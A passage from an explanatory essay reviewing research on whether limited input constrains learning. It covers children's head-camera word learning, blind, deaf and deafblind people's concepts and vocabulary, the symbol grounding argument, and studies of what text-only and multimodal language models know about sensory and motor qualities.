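These results are evidence against the idea that just any pictures or feedback will close the gap, but they are weak evidence about children. Captioned photographs differ greatly from a kitchen where a child can open the cupboards, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image features they supplied may have held entrants back. A creativity score is also unlike the reply of a parent who realizes that a child who said "cat" meant "dog".

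### Learning words from a head camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, gave a model more of what a child sees and hears. A boy wore a head-mounted camera for some hours each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the footage, which cover only about 1% of the time he was awake.

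Their model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not. The training data doesn't label which object a word refers to. But if "ball" often occurs with frames that show round things on the carpet, the model can gradually learn the connection.

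The researchers then gave it a word and four frames from the boy's footage. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances before training, so that words and scenes no longer matched, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%, only about five points above the model trained on unshuffled utterances.

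Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. This is true of common nouns in familiar surroundings, but when the researchers showed the model everyday objects on a plain white background, it scored only 34.7%, compared with 99.4% for CLIP. By age two, children understand about 300 words on average and recognise a spoon in a shop as well as at home. CLIP gained the ability to recognise things out of context from hundreds of millions of extra examples, while the child gained it some other way.

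The result also held for other children. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from the boy and two other children. The models, each trained on one child's footage, learned to connect words with objects, and some of this knowledge carried over to the other children's homes and to ordinary photographs.

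### How well speech matches what a child sees

The largest test of this kind is much less encouraging. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, used 863 hours of head-camera video from young children. They first measured how closely the speech matches the pictures, which they call semantic alignment. The method compares real pairings with random ones:

1. Transcribe the speech, and pair each utterance with a video frame from the same moment.
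2. Use CLIP to turn the frame and the utterance into lists of numbers, and calculate how similar the lists are. "Look at the ball" should score high if there is a ball in view.
3. Do this for every pair to get the distribution of real scores, P.
4. Shuffle the utterances so that each one lands on a random frame, and score the new pairs to get a second distribution, Q.
5. Calculate how different P and Q are, using a measure known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

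The divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2. The comparison for P divides each score's frequency in P by its frequency in M, takes the base-2 logarithm, and averages the result over the scores in P. The comparison for Q works the same way, and the divergence is the mean of the two. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Suppose somebody flips a coin to decide whether to show you a score from the real pairs or the shuffled ones, and you have to say which. The divergence is the number of bits of information you get from the score about the answer. You would always know the answer if the divergence were 1, while at 0 the score would be useless, because speech that accompanied a scene would match it no better than speech from another day.

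Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's video 0.012. If every utterance either clearly fit its frame or had nothing to do with it, a score of 0.012 would mean that about one utterance in 40 fit. This is plausible because adults talk to toddlers about things like lunch and the weather, often while the child is looking at something else.

The true share is probably higher, because CLIP can miss a real match. In Vong and colleagues' test, it picked the wrong frame a third of the time, so it is unreliable on blurred, tilted views from a child's forehead. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with a model also trained on video, the score rose to 0.059, or about one utterance in nine on the same assumption. Captioned photographs scored 0.969 with the new model, so the gap is still very large.

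The researchers next trained two kinds of model on each collection, keeping the amounts of data similar, and tested whether the models could match words and sentences to pictures. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The table shows the average scores.

| Training data | Alignment (CLIP) | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
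| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The matching model works much like Vong and colleagues' model, and the captioning model learns to describe images. Both still scored near chance after training on children's video. Unfamiliar words can't explain these scores, because Lin and colleagues chose the test words from each model's training text.

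To check that alignment caused the differences, the researchers shuffled some of the captions on the photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters, and 48.8% with all of them. The model can therefore cope with many wrong pairs. Even with only a quarter of the captions in place, it beat every model trained on video. It seems unable to cope when good pairs are both rare and vague.

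This is compatible with Vong and colleagues' success because the tests differ. Suppose a model either knows a word or guesses. Then a score of 61.6% with four choices means it knows about half the words, and 34.7% means it knows about an eighth. On nouns and adjectives, Lin and colleagues' matching model scored 53.4% with two choices, which means it knows about one word in 15. Vong and colleagues' high score came from a test of 22 common things the model had already seen in the same house. Lin and colleagues tested rare words as well as common ones, using pictures from outside the training video. In both studies, the models learned little that they could use elsewhere.

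Lin and colleagues think the main obstacle is how models learn, since infants succeed with this kind of input. But the models got only part of an infant's input. By Vong and colleagues' estimate of the boy's waking hours, the 863 hours of footage are about a seventh of what one child experiences between 6 and 25 months, and they came from many different homes.

### What children do with their input

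Head-camera footage also doesn't show which of the objects in view an infant looks at, as *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, an eye-tracking study, points out. The study describes earlier work with eye trackers in which infants who heard the name of a toy settled on one object instead of looking around at everything in view. If an infant usually settles on the named toy, the data it learns from are much less ambiguous than the footage suggests.

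Lin and colleagues list several things that might help a model do the same. It could learn which part of a picture goes with which part of a sentence. It could also keep track of things over time, because people often mention an object just before it appears or just after it has gone. Following a speaker's gaze and pointing might help too, as might connecting words with actions and their effects. A better learner could use gaze and pointing because they are sometimes visible in the video, but no learner could get the feeling of squeezing a sponge from it.

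Caroline Rowland and colleagues have built these ideas into a general account of how children learn language, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025). The institute estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Rowland's group argues that children are faster because they learn actively, with other people and through several senses at once. A baby who crawls to a toy, puts it in her mouth and holds it up to her father learns its shape and texture, and probably hears its name, within a few seconds. As she learns to crawl, point and talk, she can also get new kinds of input.

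This framework is a plausible reply to the recording studies, and it explains why a model trained on a child's transcripts does not get the child's opportunities to learn. However, it draws together existing research and does not show how much each ingredient contributes. Synchronised senses, helpful adults and the freedom to explore might each greatly reduce the data a child needs, or one of them might account for nearly all of the reduction. The BabyLM results do not support the framework, but captions and story scores are too crude to be strong evidence against it.

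Rowland's account also makes it harder to separate the data's contribution from the learner's. What the baby feels when she picks up the toy is input, but her urge to pick it up is part of her prior or of what she has learned so far. A learner that chooses its actions well will have better data than one that sits still in the same room.

### Weighing the two explanations

Strong evidence indicates that the words children hear don't explain why they learn so efficiently. Current models learn at least as well from subtitles or invented conversations as from speech recorded around children, and they learn far more from captioned photographs than from video recorded from a child's viewpoint. If the recordings are no better for training models than the alternatives, children's advantage must come from how they learn, from unrecorded parts of their experience, or from both.

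Bazin and colleagues offer two similar explanations for the weak effect of child-directed speech. Children may have different built-in tendencies from models, or they may respond to something in their input that models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. On either explanation, the model and the child process the same sentence differently. This doesn't establish that evolution supplies the difference, since no experiment here gave a model anything like what an infant is born with and then removed it.

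The balance between data and learning method probably varies with the skill. On ordinary grammar, models come fairly close to people after training on as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, so the trillions of words that developers use are mostly not needed for that. Better designs have already closed part of the remaining gap without adding any senses. In the 2025 BabyLM round, however, scores on a test of everyday knowledge of the world stayed below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A child can learn in the bath that sponges soak up water, while a text-only model can learn it only from what people have written. Missing senses and experience explain this gap much more naturally than they explain mistakes in grammar.

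A third difference is that children can learn a new task from a few examples after far fewer words than language models need, as Frank's board game example shows. Large language models can learn this way from examples in their instructions, but Charpentier and colleagues found that models of BabyLM size could not do so reliably. They cite research in which the internal mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, the amount of data matters a great deal to today's models, because they need a lot of it before they can learn quickly.

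These experiments are about how fast systems learn, and they don't show a limit on how intelligent a system can become. The small models stop improving because the rules limit their data, and models with more data do much better on the same tests. The results suggest that today's systems use large amounts of text to make up for weaknesses in how they learn and for experiences they never had.

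## What people who lack a sense can and cannot learn

People born blind or deaf live without one kind of input. If a mind needed every sense to reach full human intelligence, they would fall short of it. Studying them is a cleaner test than the head-camera studies, in which nobody knew how much of the child's experience the recording missed.

### Molyneux's question and restored sight

In the late seventeenth century, William Molyneux wrote to Locke about a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If this person gained sight, could they tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed, according to *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* sets out a standard reading, on which Molyneux was asking whether sight and touch share a spatial structure.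 If they do, the person should recognise the shapes at once, without first learning how felt shapes look.

To test this, researchers need people who were born with curable blindness and are old enough to follow instructions. Such people are rare in rich countries, where doctors usually operate in infancy. Project Prakash finds and treats them in India. By 2013 it had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”*.

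Researchers with the project tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of their first eye operation. Before surgery, none of them could make out shapes. In each trial, a patient examined one toy block and then had to pick it out from a pair. The patients were right 98% of the time when they did both steps by touch and 92% when they did both by sight. When they felt the first block and then had to find it by looking, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers later retested three of the patients with new shapes, two of them within a week, and all three scored well above chance without any training in between.

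The first result suggests that Molyneux was right. But Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may not yet have seen the blocks well enough to form a visual idea of their shape, and so may have had no seen shape to compare with the felt one. They did match blocks by sight, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains that on his view they could have done this with simple features, such as the number of lines. Their rapid improvement is compatible with both explanations.

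The improvement matters more than the initial failure to the question of whether inputs limit intelligence. After many years without sight, two patients needed only about a week of ordinary looking to connect sight with touch. Years of handling objects had probably taught them most of what they needed to know about shape. Other effects of gaining sight late lasted longer. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that treated children still had poor visual acuity and little familiarity with print, and that some regular schools refused to admit them.

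### Verbs of seeing

Locke and other empiricists expected people born blind to use words for light and colour without understanding them. Psychologists in the 1930s called such words "verbalisms". In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published evidence against this view, including observations of Kelli, a blind four-year-old. When somebody told her to look, she held out her hands, and when they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket.

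*There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of knowledge in 25 adults who were blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Each participant spent six to eight hours rating pairs of verbs, such as "peek" and "stare", for similarity in meaning. The researchers compared each group's average ratings with those of a separate sighted group recruited online. For verbs of seeing, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, such as "sparkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91, respectively.

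Blind and sighted participants both distinguished verbs for quick looks from verbs for long ones. Both groups also distinguished light verbs by intensity ("blaze" versus "glow") and by steadiness ("blaze" versus "flash"). The blind participants agreed with one another about these verbs as much as the sighted participants did.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that blind people may understand these verbs through their other senses. Sounds, like lights, can be intense or steady, and a blind person can feel the effort that staring takes. They consider colour a better test because people can experience it only through sight. Their objection concerns what the knowledge is made of and does not cast doubt on the finding that blind people have it. But it suggests that one sense can stand in for another, which would not help a system with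 no senses.

### Animal appearance and colour

The results for colour are more mixed. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, first by one aspect of appearance and then by another. Higher numbers in the table mean the piles agreed more closely. The last column is an index of how briefly and consistently sighted people described their own piles.

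| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | A blind person and the sighted group | A sighted person and the sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew less about animals' colour than about other aspects of their appearance, even though colour is the easiest to describe. If they learned about appearance by memorising what sighted people tell them, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is.

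The participants' mistakes support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said they have skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants picked the parrot, while most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. The inference was sometimes more accurate than looking. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

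Knowing the kind of animal doesn't help much in inferring its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. It also isn't enough to judge smaller differences in size. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

Blind people understand how colour works. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to know that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they made similar judgments about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants could also explain in detail why things have the colours they do. They had missed some facts but learned the principles, which are more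 useful for reasoning about something new.

Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is inference. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) reports a reanalysis of the animal study using a language program with no explicit rules of inference. The program represents each word by the words it appears with in large amounts of text. Its similarity measures predicted both groups' judgments of animal characteristics, but they predicted colour judgments less well, and only for the blind group. One likely reason is that people rarely write that a strawberry is red, an omission that also affects language models trained on text.

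The two explanations are compatible, because patterns in text also reveal which animals belong together. Either way, blind people's knowledge is weakest where language is a poor source and the fact is hard to infer. Reading them a list of animal colours could fill much of this gap, but it would not tell them what red looks like.

### Concepts built from other senses

Blind people may also form the same concept from different sensory information. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) compared 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood with 17 sighted ones. Both groups rated 100 nouns from 0 to 5 on how much people experience each thing through each sense. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average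 for touch was higher in the blind group, at 3.35 compared with 2.74. Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted participants did for food, musical instruments and other household things, but not for animals.

The question was about how people in general experience things, so the ratings for sight show that blind participants know how much sighted people rely on it, not that they have anything like a visual image of a peach. The higher ratings for touch are better evidence of compensation, although 17 people per group is a small sample.

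In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) looked for a similar effect in memory. They had 25 early-blind and 25 sighted Italians memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. Earlier research had found that keeping the hands behind the back makes phrases about manual actions harder to remember, perhaps because it interferes with imagining the action. Blind people explore things with their hands, so the researchers predicted that this posture would also make "to see a guitar" harder for them to remember.

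Both groups remembered fewer action phrases with their hands behind their backs. For the phrases about seeing, posture affected only the blind group, as predicted, but they remembered more with their hands behind their backs, when the theory predicted fewer. The difference between the groups suggests that blind people connect seeing with their hands in some way. But the result gives the theory little support because the effect was the opposite of the one it predicted, and somebody needs to repeat the experiment.

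There is less research on deaf people's concepts, but its findings are similar. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which deaf people who had signed from birth felt recorded sounds as vibrations. They could describe 95% of the sounds in American Sign Language, for instance by naming the source or signing that the sound was loud.

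### First words without sight

Apart from Kelli, the people in these studies of words and concepts were adults, who had had decades to make up for a missing sense. To study the effect in early childhood, Campbell and colleagues used a checklist of words and asked parents to mark the ones their child said. They compared 36 blind children, aged 14 to 57 months, with 72 sighted children whose vocabularies were the same size. The blind children were older, averaging 32 months compared with 24, because most blind children start talking later.

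Campbell and colleagues then looked at ten visual words, such as "blue" and "see", ten auditory words, such as "meow" and "loud", and ten abstract words, such as "think" and "tomorrow". The blind children said about as many of the auditory and abstract words as the sighted children did, but fewer of the visual ones. Relative to auditory words, the blind children's odds of saying a visual word (the chance that a child says it divided by the chance that the child doesn't) were about a seventh of the sighted children's. If a sighted child had an even chance of saying "blue", a blind child who was just as good at auditory words would have about a one in eight chance.

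Blind toddlers are therefore slow to start using words that blind adults understand well. The children and adults were different people, so nobody has tracked the catching up directly. But together the findings suggest that missing sight mainly affects how quickly people learn these words. Blind children have plenty of chances to learn them. As Speed and colleagues note, these children hear largely the same language as sighted children, including the most visual words.

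### Late access to a first language

Deaf children may lack this second route to knowledge. Most are born to hearing parents who don't sign, so they get little or no usable language until they receive a hearing device or their parents learn to sign. Researchers can therefore ask whether lacking language does more harm than lacking a sense.

Campbell and colleagues compared two groups of deaf children learning ASL. The 72 early learners had at least one deaf parent and had seen ASL from birth. The 36 late learners had hearing parents and first encountered ASL when they were 6 to 42 months old. The researchers again matched the groups by vocabulary, and children in both knew an average of 34% of the signs on the checklist. But the late learners were 38 months old on average, and the early learners were 26 months old. Deafness alone can't explain this gap of about a year, since all the children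 were deaf.

However, the late learners had reached this vocabulary after 22 months of access to ASL, slightly less time than the 26 months the early learners took. The results were similar for 20 deaf children who learned spoken English with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly. They were 35 months old on average, while hearing children with the same vocabulary were 24 months old, but both groups had had access to spoken language for about the same time. By this measure, late access delayed the start of vocabulary growth but did not slow it afterward.

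Campbell and colleagues had also expected late access to language to be especially harmful for abstract words such as "tomorrow", because their meanings can't be pointed at. The children with implants did have extra trouble with these words, but the late signers did not. When the researchers combined the two groups and compared them with children who had language from birth, late access lowered the odds of producing words overall but had no additional effect on abstract ones.

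The late signers' delay of about a year is longer than the blind children's eight months, but this is weak evidence that language matters more than sight. The groups used different checklists, and the late signers' parents were still learning ASL, so their children got input that was less fluent as well as later. The more basic problem is that vocabulary is a measure of language, so a child who gets less language will almost inevitably score lower on it. A fair test would use tasks that need no words, such as planning a route or remembering where things are.

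Studies of toddlers also can't show whether the effects last. The linguist Rachel Mayberry found that many deaf adults who had no usable language in early childhood still had trouble with complex sentences after decades of signing. People who had learned to speak before becoming deaf, and who started signing equally late, did much better. Since both groups were deaf and learned to sign late, the likely cause is the lack of any early language. Of the evidence on missing inputs, this comes closest to showing a ceiling, but it concerns grammar and does not show that these adults are less intelligent in other ways. The limit also depends on timing, because the same input would have been enough if it had come earlier.

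### The education of deafblind people

Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing, and then learned language through touch. Scarlet fever left Bridgman deaf and blind at age two, with little sense of smell or taste. In 1837, when she was seven, she entered Samuel Gridley Howe's school for the blind in Boston. Howe stuck raised-letter labels onto everyday objects such as keys and spoons. She learned to match the labels to the objects, then to build the words from separate letters, and finally to spell them with her fingers into another person's hand. She later studied subjects including arithmetic and geography.

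Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in 1887, when Keller was six, and began spelling words into her hand. About a month later, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller understood that the movements were a name. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and became a well-known author.

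Keller's education is strong evidence that a person who can no longer see or hear can reach a high level of intellectual achievement, as long as language can reach them some other way. It is also evidence against relying on LeCun's count of bytes, since most of what she learned came through a channel that carries far less data than the optic nerve. But she and Bridgman could both see and hear for more than a year before losing those senses, and they may have retained something from that time. Keller was also already communicating before Sullivan arrived, using dozens of signs she had invented.

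Their stories support the hypothesis about language but don't prove it, because both women gained a devoted teacher at the same time as a language, and the teaching may also explain their rapid progress. People remember these two exceptional pupils because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how most deafblind children would do with the same help. Their success only shows what is possible, but that is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent person needs continuing sight and hearing.

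### How far the comparison extends to machines

LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Adults who are blind from birth have received none, yet many of the blind participants in Bedny and colleagues' study had master's degrees. They were not a random sample of blind people, but one clear case is enough to show that a human can reach human-level intelligence without visual data on that scale.

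A language model trained only on text lacks much more than a blind person does, because it has none of a blind person's other senses. Blind people can feel that a ball is round, hear a glass break and notice that a suitcase is heavy. When somebody describes the shape of a statue they have never touched, they can relate it to shapes they have touched. Even Helen Keller, who was both deaf and blind, had touch, smell and taste. She could also move around and handle things. Most blind and deaf people can do the same, although the ability to act varies a great deal, as people born with severe motor impairments show.

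Unlike language models, blind people also have brains that evolved in animals that could see. Ostarek and Bottini describe evidence that in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision responds to language instead, and may help them follow unusually complicated sentences. The brain can apparently use a region that lacks its usual input to process other kinds of input.

Blind people can learn that bananas are yellow only because others have seen bananas and talked about them. Language models also depend on sighted people, who wrote most of their training text, and a model trains on far more of sighted people's words than any blind person hears in a lifetime. Blind people's dependence on the sighted is therefore a weaker objection to comparing them with models than it may seem. But a model lacks a teacher like Sullivan, who could see what her pupil was touching and spell the word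 for it at that moment.

The evidence from people comes from those who lack one or two senses but have the others. It gives good reason to doubt that any particular sense is indispensable, and it suggests that people can learn from language much of what a missing sense would have taught them. But it can't show how much a learner that had never sensed anything could learn from language, because no such person has ever taken part in an experiment.

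## What models learn about the physical world from text alone

A language model trained only on text is the closest thing we have to a learner that has never sensed anything. Some critics argue that such a model can't learn what any word means. If they are right, training on text alone imposes a limit that neither more text nor a better network could raise.

### The argument that form cannot yield meaning

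In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a machine's symbols could have meaning for the machine itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would send you to more characters you couldn't read. You could study the whole book and learn only which characters go together. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's conclusion that symbols can't all get their meaning from other symbols, so some must get it from a relation to the world.

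According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed solving this problem by grounding a basic set of symbols in sensory representations, then combining those symbols to supply the rest of language. For example, somebody who has seen horses and stripes can work out what a zebra looks like from the words "striped horse". On this proposal, a system needs some contact with the world, but it doesn't need to have sensed everything it can talk about. Harnad was writing about older AI programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that he did not aim his argument at neural networks.

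Bender and Koller (2020) extended it to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. By "form" they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. By "meaning" they mean a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from e to the right i. Their argument then runs:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
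2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets very good at predicting B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can make small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies with a compliment and A doesn't notice. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar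 question in 2019, its output, "You're not going to get away with this!", contained no useful advice either.

Their conclusion about meaning follows almost directly from their definition. Their conclusion about behaviour, that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, is the one that matters for a ceiling on intelligence, and their own example no longer supports it. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. These chatbots have also learned from images and human feedback, so they don't strictly refute a claim about text alone. But the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models are trained on far more text, including survival guides.

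The third premise is the weakest. You can draw an accurate map of fifty unnamed towns from the straight-line distances between them, although you won't know which way to turn it or whether it is a mirror image. If you then learn the locations of three towns that aren't in a line, you can place the other forty-seven. If text preserves the relations between things as well as those distances preserve the layout of the towns, a model could learn the structure of the world from text and would need only a few links between the text and the things it describes. This fits Harnad's idea of a small grounded vocabulary.

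### What text inherits from its authors

Text probably preserves some of these relations because the people who write it can perceive the world. They write "thunder" near "lightning" because the two occur together. They describe lemons and limes in similar terms because the fruits are similar. A model that predicts their words well will pick up these patterns without having seen a storm or tasted a lime.

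*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this reply. The researchers gave Llama 3, a text-only model, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it name the thing described. After 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the similarities between its internal representations of different objects to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for an older method that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. So a model trained only on text had learned some of the information people use to compare pictured objects.

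In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé accepted that the statistics of text mirror the structure of the world, but argued that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compared two ways a person with a question can form a belief about the world. The person can consult reliable sources and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret its output. People also have direct experience of the world, which the model's route lacks. The model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", while the people who write and read the sentence connect it to a city.

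Floridi and colleagues call a model's answer sound if every claim in it is one that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. They write this as P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), where P_AI is the set of claims in the answer, P_human is the set that person could draw, and h is the questioner's situation. Any other claim counts as a hallucination, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented for a customer. They think such errors are inevitable in a system that can't check its words against the world.

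Mollo and Millière are more optimistic. They think some of a model's internal states may really refer to things in the world, for instance because human feedback has trained the model to get facts right. Floridi and colleagues reply that this reference is borrowed from the people who wrote the text. But Chalmers thinks borrowed reference is enough for thought, since a being that had never sensed anything could still think about Barack Obama through other people's use of his name.

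"Circumvent" reasonably describes where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't imply a limit on what the model can do with that knowledge. A student who copies a correct map will find the station as easily as the surveyor who drew it. Still, the model's dependence on writers suggests that it should know most about things people often write about, and least about things they do without putting into words.

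### Rating words for sight, smell and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern. The researchers took about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 qualities. Seven of the qualities were not directly about the senses or the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a thing by smell. Five were about movement, such as how much people experience a thing through leg movements. The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters had received.

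Because people disagree about such ratings, the researchers compared how closely a model's ratings matched one person's with how closely two people's matched each other. The table shows the number of qualities on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than another person would.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
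| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

A comparison of how the words relate to one another gave similar results. The models' arrangement of the words was closest to people's for the non-sensorimotor qualities and generally furthest from it for the motor ones. To explain the weakness on movement, Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move than about how things look, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More text could help if the first explanation is right, but the second would be closer to a real limit on what models can learn from text. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

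The models with visual training were also closer to people on qualities related to vision. The more closely people's ratings of a quality tracked their ratings for sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images. Its ratings for taste also improved, although pictures contain little information about flavour. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. The researchers add that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Since DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from better training on text.

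*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison and found a smaller benefit from images. It tested pairs of models, each consisting of a text-only model and a version built by adding vision to it. The 1,400 multiple-choice questions included which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Adding vision raised the average score across four pairs by 2.3 percentage points. The best model overall scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. The models did worst on visual questions, especially those about rotating a shape or imagining the position of a body.

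All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models know. Xu, Peng and colleagues collected their GPT ratings in mid-2023, and Yang and colleagues' best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The order of difficulty is more informative, because it is the order we would expect for a learner that depends on other people's descriptions. A model can correctly rate roses as fragrant without having smelled one, as with the blind participants' ratings for sight.

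### What models know and what they bring up

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice", which don't refer to anything a person can point at. Many psychologists think people understand these words through their own experiences. "Art", for example, might make somebody think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

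The researchers repeated an experiment in which people listed what came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They asked 21 models to do the same, with four answers per word, and sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and mere word association. They then calculated how often each category came up for each word and correlated the models' figures with people's. A model scores well on emotions if it brings them up for the same words that make people think of them.

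The best model's average correlation was 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.33 and people reached 0.91. Models gave more word associations than people and mentioned inner states less often. They were much more similar to one another than to people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

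The results changed when the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, including colour, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside some models that tracked qualities such as "social". When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model produced more answers of the matching kind.

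The contrast suggests that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it unprompted the way people do. Someone who knows that funerals are sad may still define "funeral" as a ceremony for the dead. A model's habit of answering with related words could come from its lack of feelings and a body, or equally from post-training that rewards answers in the style of a reference book. A lack of knowledge would be better evidence for a ceiling than this habit, which developers can change with further training.

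The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 may also overstate how much models differ from people. The human figure compares the averages of two groups, and one person's answers would match a group's less closely. The test doesn't isolate learning from text either, since the three leading models named above can all process images. If training on images were enough to give a model a human-like concept of "art", these models should have done better.

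### How text prepares a model to see

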